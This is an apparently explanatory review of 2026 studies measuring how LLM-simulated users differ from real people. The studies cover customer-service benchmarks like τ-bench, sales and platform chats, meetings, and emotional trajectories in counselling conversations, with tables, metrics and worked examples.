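Two studies used τ-bench, a common test for customer-service assistants. In each task, a customer with written instructions asks an assistant to do something such as return an order or change a flight, and a program checks whether the assistant made the right changes to a database. A language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

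The table shows the share of customers' messages with each feature when GPT-4o played the customer and when people did. A message counts as polite if it contains a word such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry", and as short if it has at most three words.

| Feature of the message | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| *Zhou and colleagues* | | |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
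| Suggests trying something else | 19.1% | 8.4% |
| *Seshadri and colleagues* | | |
| Polite | 39.2% | 19.9% |
| Contains a question | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The evidence is more consistent on politeness than on message length. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's messages averaged 13.4 words, within the range for the different groups of people (11.2 to 14.8).

Zhou and colleagues give examples of a person and GPT-4o playing the customer in the same task. When the assistant asked for a name, a ZIP code and an order number, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight messages to return an air purifier, and GPT-4o needed three. In another task, the assistant found the wrong flight booking, and the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. With GPT-4o as the customer, the assistant pointed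 out that a booking didn't match the trip GPT-4o had described. GPT-4o apologised and asked the assistant to add three bags to that booking anyway.

To score the likeness, the researchers compared how often a feature occurred in the simulation (M) and among people (H):

likeness = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal rates score 100, and GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. An overall score averages results like these with measures of how often the assistant succeeded and how customers rated it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Newer models were not reliably better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

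The people in both studies were also playing roles, so the comparison is weaker evidence about anger than records of real complaints. On a subset of 50 tasks, people used words of emotion or frustration in 1.3 per cent of their messages, the same rate as GPT-5-mini. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators lack realistic frustration, but participants with no money at stake were not very frustrated either.

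### A simulated complaint and a realistic one

In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform. They gave models each user's profile, earlier behaviour and current situation. In the customer-service chats, the models had to write the user's next message. Real users often expressed strong negative emotion, but the models' messages were mostly neutral or positive. The models favoured phrases such as "Could you", "I would like" and "May I ask", while real users' most frequent terms included "Refund", "Fake", "Broken" and "Hurry up".

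An invented complaint about a cracked kettle, in the simulated style, might read: "Hello! I recently received my kettle, and unfortunately it arrived with a crack in it. Could you please help me with this? I would like a refund. My order number is 48213. Thank you so much!"

A more realistic customer might open with "kettle came broken". When the assistant asks for the order number, she writes "dont have it". When it asks for a photo, she writes "sent one yesterday" and, before it can answer, "are you refunding me or not".

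Both customers want a refund, but the second is much harder to serve. The first puts the problem, the request and the order number in one message. With the second, the assistant has to find the order some other way and work out what happened to yesterday's photo. She doesn't ask for the refund until she is already annoyed.

### Agreeable users who resemble one another

Models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash also overestimated how often Kuaishou users liked, shared or bought something, by 40 to 60 per cent. Real users did so in fewer than 10 per cent of the cases where they could have.

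The simulated users were also too much alike. Chen and colleagues described each user by how often they took each of 19 actions, then compared how much one user varied over time with how much users differed from each other. The ratio of the first to the second was about 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones, so two simulated users differed hardly more than one simulated user did from one period to the next. The researchers describe the overall result as a drift towards a "positive average person".

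Simulated chatbot users differ from real ones in a similar way. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real chats on 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications, with chats in which seven simulators pursued the same goals. It examined eight aspects of the user's behaviour: intentions, feedback to the chatbot, emotion, personal details, knowledge, length, style and errors. Simulated users generally gave far more positive feedback, expressed joy more often and shared more personal details.

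The simulators failed in different ways. The total variation distance between real and simulated feedback, on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier for classifiers, was 0.45 for GPT-4o-mini and about 0.27 for GPT-5.2. With a detailed persona, GPT-5.2 came within 0.02 of real users on emotion, but it wrote 2,102 words per conversation, compared with their 150. UserLM, a small model trained on real users' messages, came closest in feedback (0.07). However, some of the test chats came from the same collection as its training data, and it scored poorly (62.0) as a customer in Zhou and colleagues' study.

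An agreeable simulator is especially misleading when the real person would have said no. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in each conversation, a model read everything so far and wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified both that message and the real one. The simulator's behaviour almost exactly matched that of customers who went on to buy. Customers who did not buy showed resistance in 25.1 per cent of their real messages but only 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. Their simulated messages showed them weighing up the purchase 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 21.9 per cent for the real messages, for example by asking about the price when the real customer had said "not now" and stopped replying.

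### Friction in group conversations

Conversations also go wrong in ways that have little to do with manners. Kamoi and colleagues built a test, CoCoEval, that counts instances of ten such behaviours. Five are inconsistent, such as contradicting oneself or misunderstanding someone, and five are uncollaborative, such as interrupting or giving an evasive answer.

The researchers took 300 excerpts from real business, academic and government meetings and from debates. A model received a summary of the conversation and its latest 30 turns, and wrote the next 30 turns for all the speakers. OpenAI's o4-mini then checked every turn of the real and simulated continuations for each behaviour. The table gives the average number of turns per continuation that showed each behaviour. GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time, both before and after fine-tuning on real meetings and debates.

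| Behaviour | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inconsistent* | | | |
| Contradicting oneself | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Getting a fact wrong | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Misunderstanding someone | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Giving redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Repeating earlier information | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| *Uncollaborative* | | | |
| Persistently disagreeing | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
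| Interrupting | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Going off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Answering evasively | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Leaving one's intention unclear | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 practically never produced six of the ten behaviours. It persistently disagreed more often than people did, but only because of one set of debates, where it did so 1.40 times per continuation, compared with 0.34 for people. The model could therefore keep up a conflict when the situation called for one. The behaviours it left out were mostly accidental friction, such as misunderstandings and half-answers. In a smaller test with 25 conversations, where it played a chatbot's user, it was more agreeable than real users, persistently disagreeing 0.20 times per conversation compared with their 0.92.

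The counts for people are rough. Five human annotators checked 1,080 turns and found 9.8 unclear intentions on average, while o4-mini found 42. It also found about twice as many evasive answers as they did, but only a third of the interruptions. People in the meetings and debates were therefore probably clearer than the table shows, and interrupted more. The zeros for GPT-4.1's unclear and evasive turns are more trustworthy, because o4-mini tends to overcount both and still found none.

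Kamoi and colleagues then listed the ten behaviours in the prompt and told the models to show them as often as the speakers had in the conversation so far. People scored 5.7 for collaboration on a scale from 1 to 10. With the instruction, GPT-4.1 fell from 8.6 to 1.3 when it wrote one turn at a time. When it wrote all 30 turns at once, it scored 9.4, so the instruction had almost no effect. GPT-5.1 scored 4.5, fairly close to the human score, but its speakers misunderstood each other unnaturally often. In one simulated meeting, a professor has to correct the same misunderstanding repeatedly.

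Fine-tuning brought GPT-4.1's collaboration score to 5.7, the same as people's. This match means little because, as the table shows, the fine-tuned model repeated information about five times as often as people did. In one example, its speakers just take turns saying "Exactly", "That's right" and "Okay".

### Newer models object at the wrong moments

By late 2026, not every simulator agreed too much. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed with an opinion the user had stated. Several models wrote the user's next message, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back against the assistant.

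| Who wrote the user's message | Pushback after disagreement | Pushback after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five models pushed back more than people. To see whether they did so at the right moments, Huang calculated how much more often each writer objected after disagreement than after agreement, and compared the result with people's. For GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, this is

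D = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points

A value of 0 would mean that the model reacted to disagreement as strongly as people do. The other four models were closer to 0, although Huang tested the Claude models on only about 200 conversations.

Playing the user, GPT-6 Luna objected mainly when the assistant was wrong. After the assistant agreed with the user, the model pushed back 16 per cent of the time if their shared opinion was right and 58 per cent if it was wrong. People did so 7 and 12 per cent of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then restated the argument, whereas the model explained why it was wrong.

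Some of the extra pushback may come from the judge, which Huang did not check against human labels made for this study. The judge missed more than half of the disagreements in a public test collection, as well as some cases where a real user objected by only repeating a request. People who object that briefly would seem more compliant than they were.

### What unrealistic users do to a test

An assistant that deals only with patient, articulate customers gets less practice at the difficult parts of customer service. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6 per cent of Zhou and colleagues' tasks when the customers were people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the easiest ones. When GPT-5.1 filled in the customer's questionnaire, it also rated the assistant much higher than people had for human-likeness, and higher for willingness to use it again.

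An assistant's measured success rate can depend on which model simulates the customer. Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the assistant on the full set of 115 retail tasks, changing only the customer model. The success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the assistant.

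They also examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. The customer caused 62 per cent of the failures when a person played the role and 40 per cent when a model did, for instance by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. Developers who test with simulated customers would therefore pay more attention to the assistant's own mistakes and less to its trouble with confused customers. But the experiment may have caused some of the human errors, since participants could misread the instructions about somebody else's order, while real customers usually know what they bought.

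Simulated customers do not make every task look easier. Seshadri and colleagues sorted their 18 tasks into six levels by how often the assistant succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They measured the mismatch with real people as

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For American participants the error was 15.1 percentage points. At the level where the assistant succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it managed only 39.0 per cent with people. Yet the tasks on which it had always failed with simulated customers went well in 30.8 per cent of the human conversations. Part of that difference is a matter of luck in the sorting. A task with a 20 per cent chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of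 the time, and then do better on the next attempt.

Both studies rely on τ-bench's automatic check, whose results often differ from customers' judgements. Zhou and colleagues' participants considered 70.6 per cent of the conversations that it marked as failures to be successful. The exact success rates are therefore doubtful, though the check was the same for people and simulators.

The harm could be greater when developers use simulated people to train an assistant as well as to test it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that such training generally relies on role-playing models, which tend to be predictable and cooperative. In Chen's sales conversations, simulated customers considered the offer after 75 per cent of sales pitches, while real customers did so after 45 per cent. A sales agent trained on the simulated customers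 would learn that pressure works better than it does.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of assistants stays the same.

### Asking for less politeness

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini less polite by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, still well above people's 11 per cent. The share of its words that came in the first two messages fell from 43 to 38 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for people. But uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from people's 6 per cent, and emotional language became rarer instead of more frequent. The overall likeness score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

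Seshadri and colleagues made a smaller change, telling GPT-4o to use polite words at most once or twice in a conversation. The assistant's success rate fell from 50.0 to 46.7 per cent. The calibration error shrank for some groups, such as Indian participants (by 6.2 points), and grew for others. Eleven of the 18 tasks also moved to a different difficulty level, which the researchers take as a sign that the prompt matters. But each level is based on only five runs, and repeating the runs with the old prompt would probably have moved about half of the tasks.

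Chen told the simulated customers that they could be uninterested, curt or impatient. This cut the average error to a fifth, but the simulator still could not distinguish the customers who should lose interest from those who should not. It now made the eventual buyers too reluctant, and the contrast between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed.

Huang had the same difficulty with pushback. Showing GPT-6 Luna real users' replies from similar situations brought its overall rate of objections closer to people's, but it still objected equally often whether the assistant had agreed or disagreed. When Huang told it to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed, it contradicted its own character less often but still disputed criticism that was wrong. A prompt can change how often a model is rude or stubborn more easily than it can make the model rude or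 stubborn at the moments a particular person would be.

### Differences between real users

A single simulated customer also has to represent people who differ. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the assistant completed 50.6 per cent of tasks for White Americans who mostly used Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for Black Americans who mostly used African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was almost 19 percentage points among people aged 55 and over, although only 22 people in the Black group were that old. Differences between young adults in the four countries could be due to chance.

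Politeness does not explain the gap, since the two American groups used polite words about equally often (19.1 and 19.7 per cent of messages). The assistant chose the right action but got its details wrong in 39.0 per cent of tasks with Black participants, compared with 25.2 per cent with White participants. A test with the standard simulated customer would not have revealed this difference. The simulated customer's calibration error was 11.7 points for the White participants and 20.3 for the Black participants.

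GPT-4o, playing the customer, used polite words in 39.2 per cent of its messages, compared with 24.0 per cent for the most polite group of participants. When the researchers gave the simulated customer a typical first name and a home in Mumbai, Nairobi or Lagos, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed for Nigerians. Much of this may be noise, because the messages contained no obvious traces of the country and success rates varied by four to seven points between runs with the same prompt.

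## How emotion changes over a conversation

Simulated customers often get the timing of emotional changes wrong, and timing matters even more in conversations meant to make someone feel better. A frightened person may calm down gradually, or stay frightened until the goodbyes and then suddenly cheer up. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to follow one speaker's emotion from message to message and check whether it changes in response to the other speaker. Most of this research uses counselling and emotional-support conversations.

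### From messages to a trajectory

Gong and colleagues took their method from *Empath*, which largely the same team wrote. A program takes the emotion label that a language model has given each message and looks it up in a dictionary of words that people have rated for pleasantness. If the rating is v, on a scale from 0 to 1, the distress score of the message is

d = 1 − v

Fear scores 0.96, anxiety 0.79, a neutral message 0.53, gratitude 0.08 and hope 0.05. The researchers use the same ratings to sort the emotions into negative, neutral and positive sentiment. Because conversations differ in length, they stretch or shrink each series of scores to twenty points before averaging.

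Four measures describe how a speaker's emotion changes over a conversation. The sentiment change rate is the share of neighbouring pairs of the speaker's messages that differ in sentiment. Recovery onset is the point in the conversation, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, at which distress first falls to 0.33 or less. Persistence is the share of later messages in which distress stays at 0.33 or less. The final-fifth share is the share of the total fall in distress that occurs in the last 20 per cent of the messages.

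The scores capture the kind of emotion but not its strength. "Maybe it'll work out" and "I can't wait to move" could both get the label "hopeful" and so score 0.05. Faint hope after a terrible week therefore looks like almost complete relief.

### Two conversations with the same ending

Suppose the tenant whose landlord has sold the flat sends ten messages to a friend, and her emotions change unevenly along the way. The friend's questions about dates and deposits make her more agitated. She becomes hopeful when the friend mentions a cousin with a spare room, then worried again when she learns the room has gone. She gives her moving date in a flat tone, then brightens when the friend offers to come to viewings.

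In another version, where the turn is sudden, the friend sends the same messages, but the news about the room makes no difference. She stays frightened until the friend says it is getting late. Then she says she feels hopeful and thanks the friend.

| Her message | Uneven path | Sudden turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | anxiety, 0.79 | anxiety, 0.79 |
| 2 | stress, 0.83 | stress, 0.83 |
| 3 | overwhelm, 0.70 | fear, 0.96 |
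| 4 | anxiety, 0.79 | overwhelm, 0.70 |
| 5 | stress, 0.83 | stress, 0.83 |
| 6 | hopeful, 0.05 | worry, 0.83 |
| 7 | worry, 0.83 | stress, 0.83 |
| 8 | neutral, 0.53 | anxiety, 0.79 |
| 9 | hopeful, 0.05 | hopeful, 0.05 |
| 10 | gratitude, 0.08 | gratitude, 0.08 |

Both conversations start at 0.79 and end at 0.08, but sentiment changes four times in nine steps in the uneven path and once in the sudden turn. The next table compares the two with the averages for the human support chats that Gong and colleagues used as their reference.

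| Measure | Uneven path | Sudden turn | Human support chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment change rate | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Recovery onset | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Persistence | 50% | 100% | 53% |
| Final-fifth share | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

No measure is enough on its own. The sudden turn has perfect persistence, for example, but only because a single message follows the recovery.

### Ten collections of counselling conversations

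The human baseline is ESConv, the collection of peer-support chats mentioned earlier. The supporters were crowdworkers trained in a three-stage method of exploring the problem, giving comfort and suggesting action. The first message from the person seeking help was negative in 95.2 per cent of the chats, and their last was positive in 67.3 per cent.

Gong and colleagues compared ESConv with nine other collections. Two of these, AnnoMI and PsyDial, are partly human. AnnoMI consists of filmed demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people change habits such as drug use. PsyDial keeps the messages of real Chinese counsellors, with some editing, but GPT-4o rewrote everything the patients said. Models wrote all of the other seven collections. Four came from other research groups, and Gong and colleagues generated the other three with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5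 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those three contain 2,050 conversations in total. Either one model wrote the whole conversation or two models played the patient and the counsellor. One of the three collections contains both kinds, so it has two rows in the table.

| Collection | Who wrote it | Sentiment change rate | Never changed | Ended positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | People | 0.386 | 0.8% | 67.3% |
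| AnnoMI | People, performing | 0.407 | 5.4% | 27.7% |
| PsyDial | Human counsellor, model patient | 0.335 | 0.6% | 56.9% |
| CACTUS | One model, following a plan | 0.211 | 4.0% | 78.2% |
| PsychEval | One model, following a plan | 0.508 | 0.0% | 48.0% |
| SimPsyDial | Two models | 0.330 | 1.5% | 84.2% |
| PsyChain | Several models in a chain | 0.220 | 0.3% | 88.2% |
| Baseline | Two models | 0.064 | 56.9% | 7.2% |
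| Dual Agent | Two models | 0.121 | 43.7% | 19.5% |
| Baseline | One model | 0.135 | 17.3% | 48.3% |
| Zero-shot | One model | 0.242 | 0.4% | 60.8% |

The generated conversations differ from the human chats in opposite directions. In the researchers' own two-model conversations, patients mostly stayed distressed, largely because the prompt told the patient to doubt suggestions and to stay with the emotion instead of jumping to solutions. The two models also often failed to end a conversation and continued until the program stopped them. After several turns, the model playing the patient sometimes began to act as the counsellor.

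Patients in CACTUS and SimPsyDial end on a positive note more often than real people do, and the way both collections were made steered patients towards recovery. The model that wrote CACTUS was given in advance the more helpful thought that the patient should reach. In SimPsyDial, the counsellor had instructions to ask the patient towards the end to summarise what had improved, and the program stopped the conversation when the counsellor used a farewell phrase. PsychEval has the highest change rate of all because its prompt required ups and downs, some resistance and changes of subject.

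The emotional trajectories of the generated conversations are also too similar to one another. Gong and colleagues sorted all the trajectories into five typical shapes, from early resolution to high distress that never resolves. No shape accounts for more than 30 per cent of the human chats, but 93 per cent of the two-model Baseline conversations show unresolved high distress, and 57 per cent of PsyChain's show distress declining slowly from a high level. CACTUS and SimPsyDial have a mix closer to the human one, but their trajectories are still more alike, on average, than those of the human chats.

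### How much depends on the human reference

The change rates are hard to compare because the conversations differ in length. The rate is the share of neighbouring messages between which the patient's sentiment changes, so it falls when the same ups and downs are spread over a longer conversation. Human chats in ESConv average 30 messages and the Zero-shot conversations average 87. If the patient writes half the messages, a human chat has about five changes of sentiment and a Zero-shot conversation about ten, so the Zero-shot patients change more often in total, though less often per message. The Zero-shot patients also first turn positive at message 16, compared with message 6 for people, but both points are about a fifth of the way through an average conversation.

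The setting also differs. Gong and colleagues asked the models for conversations with Crisis Text Line, a charity whose volunteers support people in crisis by text message. ESConv's conversations are not from a crisis service, and people in crisis may stay distressed for longer. *Empath* is a closer comparison because it examined 2,478 real Crisis Text Line conversations. After a negative message, the help-seeker's next message was also negative 84.1 per cent of the time. Together with the other transition rates, this implies that sentiment changed in about 23 per cent of pairs of neighbouring messages, well below ESConv's 38.6 per cent and about the same as the Zero-shot conversations' 24.2 per cent.

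The two studies used different models to label emotions, and the crisis-line study's model rarely assigned a neutral label, which left fewer opportunities for change. Even so, a synthetic crisis chat that looks unnaturally steady compared with ESConv may be about as changeable as a real crisis chat. The two-model conversations, at 6 and 12 per cent, are too steady compared with either ESConv or real crisis chats.

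### Measuring turn-by-turn responsiveness

A trajectory can have a realistic shape even if the patient ignores everything the counsellor does. To measure responsiveness, Gong and colleagues examined sets of three messages: one from the patient, the counsellor's reply and the patient's next message. They asked how much the reply helps to predict the patient's next state once the current state is known. The quantity is called conditional mutual information:

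I(X_t; Y_{t+1} | Y_t) = Σ p(x, y, y′) × log₂ [ p(y′ | x, y) / p(y′ | y) ]

Y_t is the patient's current distress (low, medium or high) and Y_{t+1} is their distress in the next message. X_t is either the counsellor's strategy, such as asking a question or making a suggestion, or the emotion in the counsellor's reply. The fraction compares two predictions of the patient's next distress level, one that uses the reply (x) and one that does not. If the reply makes no difference, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the total are both 0.

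The score is measured in bits. Suppose a very distressed patient is equally likely to feel better or no better in the next message, and the counsellor asks a question half the time and makes a suggestion the other half. If suggestions always helped and questions never did, knowing the strategy would remove all the uncertainty, and the score would be 1 bit. If patients felt better after 62 per cent of suggestions and 38 per cent of questions, the score would be about 0.04 bits. ESConv scores 0.039 for strategy, so even in conversations between people, strategy is only weakly linked to how the patient feels next. It scores 0.019 for emotion, which is equivalent to 58 and 42 per cent.

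The researchers had to correct for two things that can raise the score even when neither speaker is responding to the other. One is chance, because some strategy will seem to help in any limited sample. To correct for chance, they repeatedly shuffled the counsellor's replies among moments when the patient was in the same state, recalculated the score each time, and subtracted the average from the original score.

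The other is the stage of the conversation. Counsellors tend to ask questions early and make suggestions late, and patients tend to be distressed early and calmer late. Suggestions would then predict relief even if both speakers were just following a timetable, like the tenant who cheers up when it is time to say goodbye. Gong and colleagues therefore shuffled replies only within the same fifth of the conversation. This keeps the timetable in the shuffled data, so subtracting the shuffled average removes its effect:

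adjusted score = observed score − average score after shuffling within each fifth

After this adjustment, all the fully synthetic collections scored significantly lower than ESConv for emotion, with scores of 0.001 to 0.009 bits. Most also scored lower for strategy, but CACTUS (0.040) and PsychEval (0.034) matched the human chats. Gong and colleagues attribute these matches to joint authorship. A model that writes both sides from a plan can have the counsellor make a suggestion because the patient's relief comes next, so the suggestion predicts the relief even though no one has reacted to it. PsyDial's emotion score matches the human one (0.020) partly for the same reason, since GPT-4o could see the counsellor's later messages when it wrote the patient's.

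A low score is not enough to identify a machine, because coupling can evidently be low between people too. People played both roles in AnnoMI, yet it scored 0.012 for strategy, lower than SimPsyDial (0.016) and the Zero-shot conversations (0.014). However, AnnoMI has only 130 usable conversations, and the actors were demonstrating a technique.

The categories are also coarse. Offering a cousin's spare room and advising the tenant to take a deep breath both count as suggestions. If she brightened at the offer and was annoyed by the advice, she would be very responsive, but the measure would average the two reactions. It records whether the type of reply predicts distress, which is only part of how people respond to each other.

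### Asking the model for a more natural recovery

Gong and colleagues tested whether a vague prompt might explain the missing dynamics. They added instructions aimed at particular measures and generated 100 conversations with each addition and 100 without it. In one instruction, they told the model that a patient should not recover just because the conversation is ending, and that relief should build over several turns. In another, they said that the patient's next emotion should respond to the emotional quality of the counsellor's last message. In a third, they asked the model to consider, before each patient message, how well the counsellor had addressed the patient's concern.

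The researchers first ran the experiments on GPT-4o, then repeated them on three newer models. Each cell below shows the result without the relevant instruction, then with it.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended positive | 53 → 58% | 70 → 71% | 64 → 71% | 44 → 51% | 67% |
| Recovery onset | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.56 |
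| Final-fifth share | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.64 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Persistence | 41 → 46% | 17 → 20% | 20 → 28% | 24 → 27% | 53% |
| Strategy coupling (bits) | 0.007 → 0.013 | 0.010 → 0.009 | 0.009 → 0.012 | 0.011 → 0.008 | 0.039 |
| Emotion coupling (bits) | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.005 → 0.002 | 0.009 → 0.008 | 0.019 |

The instructions moved parts of the overall arc closer to the human values, most clearly the final-fifth share. The other changes are less certain. With 100 conversations in each group, a difference of five or seven percentage points in positive endings would often occur by chance. GPT-6.1 Sol's recovery onset also moved away from the human value.

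Responsiveness hardly changed. None of the three newer models closed as much as 15 per cent of the gap in strategy or emotion coupling. GPT-4o's strategy coupling rose enough to close about a fifth of the gap, though the instruction about responding concerned the counsellor's emotion and not the strategy. Gong and colleagues treat this rise as slight, and GPT-4o's emotion coupling remained close to zero.

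The newer models' emotional arcs were not closer in shape to people's either. With the original prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.083, Claude Sonnet 5.5 0.304, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.348 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.534, on a scale where 0 means the same mix of the five shapes as in the human chats. All four improved when instructed to vary the patients' circumstances, but GPT-6.1 Sol only reached 0.497.

Gong and colleagues also measured the average change in the patient's distress after each counsellor message. It was −0.041 for people and about −0.01 for every model, with or without the instruction. Much of this gap comes from the length of the simulated chats, and no instruction about responsiveness could have removed that part. The original prompt asked for 60 to 80 messages, more than twice as many as in a human chat, so the same total relief would average less than 0.02 per message.

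The original prompt also conflicted with the new instructions. The researchers kept its schedule by message number, which included a reminder at message 50 to start thinking about closure. More importantly, a single model wrote each whole conversation, so there was no separate counsellor to respond to. The experiments provide good evidence that a few added sentences do not make a scripted patient responsive, but they don't show whether the same sentences would help a model that is talking to a person.

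### What the labels add to the crisis-line results

*Empath* compares real crisis-line conversations with ones that models wrote. The real ones came from people who identified as Black and wanted to talk about grief. About 91 per cent of these started with a negative emotion and 71 per cent ended with a positive one, much like ESConv. In between, people kept moving in and out of distress. A negative message led directly to a positive one 14.9 per cent of the time, compared with 10.3 per cent in the synthetic conversations. The move from hopeless to hopeful was among the ten most common transitions for real texters, but the synthetic top ten included no move from a negative to a positive emotion.

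The emotion labels may be unreliable. The researchers could not send the messages to an outside company without risking the texters' privacy, so they labelled them with a small Llama model on their own computers. On 493 messages that people had also labelled, the model agreed with them 30 per cent of the time when choosing from 37 emotions with the preceding messages visible. It correctly classified sentiment as negative, neutral or positive 84 per cent of the time, in a test without the preceding messages.

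Measures of change are sensitive to labelling errors, even at 84 per cent accuracy. If the errors were independent, a speaker whose mood never changed would still appear to change sentiment between more than a quarter of neighbouring messages. Errors are probably more common in real messages, with their slang and half-finished sentences, than in a language model's tidier ones. That would make people look more changeable than they are. In one example the researchers give, the labelling model called a texter "hopeful" for mentioning that a son understood, although the message was about being alone.

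The emotion labels depend heavily on how much of the conversation the labelling model sees. With only one message at a time, the label changed between 84 per cent of pairs of neighbouring messages from real texters. With the five previous messages as well, that figure fell to 64 per cent, and the share of conversations ending on a positive note rose from 38 to 64 per cent. For the synthetic conversations, the researchers included ten earlier messages instead of five, which could have made the synthetic texters' emotions look steadier and may account for some of the difference between the two groups. The topics also differed, since only some of the synthetic conversations were about grief.

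The dictionary also causes problems because it rates "longing" as pleasant, so a message of longing for a dead parent counts as positive. The label "self" is another problem because it covers both self-awareness and self-doubt. Gong and colleagues later split that label in two.

In their own study, they used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and checked it against two other models, with no people involved. The three agreed on sentiment in 79 to 88 per cent of messages, and their distress scores were closely correlated (r = 0.81 to 0.85).

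### Therapy videos and the size of emotional swings

Researchers can score the words themselves instead of using labelling models. In *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built RealCBT, a collection of 76 cognitive behavioural therapy sessions from YouTube and Vimeo. They compared 58 of these with ten samples from CACTUS that had the same mix of problems. A program moved a ten-word window through each transcript and averaged the words' ratings for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how agitated) and dominance (how much in control). The standard deviation of these averages measures how much a speaker's emotional language varies.

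Real counsellors consistently varied more than synthetic ones in both valence (how positive or negative they sounded) and arousal. Real clients also varied slightly more in arousal, and the difference was significant for six of the ten samples. Synthetic clients varied more in valence, with a standard deviation of 0.152 compared with 0.131 for real clients, but the difference was significant for only one sample. The paper's summary that real sessions have greater emotional variability therefore does not hold for client valence.

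This is compatible with the low change rate of CACTUS in Gong and colleagues' study, because standard deviation measures how widely emotion varies, while change rate measures how often it changes. In the tenant's two conversations, the standard deviation of distress is almost the same, 0.33 for the uneven path and 0.31 for the sudden turn, although the uneven path changes sentiment four times as often. One large swing from despair to hope can produce as much overall variation as several smaller ones. Synthetic clients may show the full range of emotion but change sentiment too few times.

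Wang and colleagues also found that the synthetic clients returned to their usual valence faster after a swing, in all ten comparisons. They then measured how closely one client's valence followed another's over the session. The average correlation was 0.22 between two synthetic clients, 0.02 between two real ones, and 0.01 between a real and a synthetic client. Because real clients resemble each other so little, even a perfect imitation would score about 0.02 against them, so the 0.01 does not show a failure to imitate real trajectories, as Wang and colleagues conclude. The correlation among the synthetic clients is better evidence, because it suggests that they share a weak common arc.

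The videos may not represent real therapy well. The search terms included "CBT role play" and "CBT case study", so some of the clients were probably acting. People who let a session appear online may also differ from other clients, and 91 per cent of those in the collection had a positive attitude to the session. The word ratings also miss context, so "happy" is rated as pleasant even in "not happy".

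### Steadier emotion in chats about mental health

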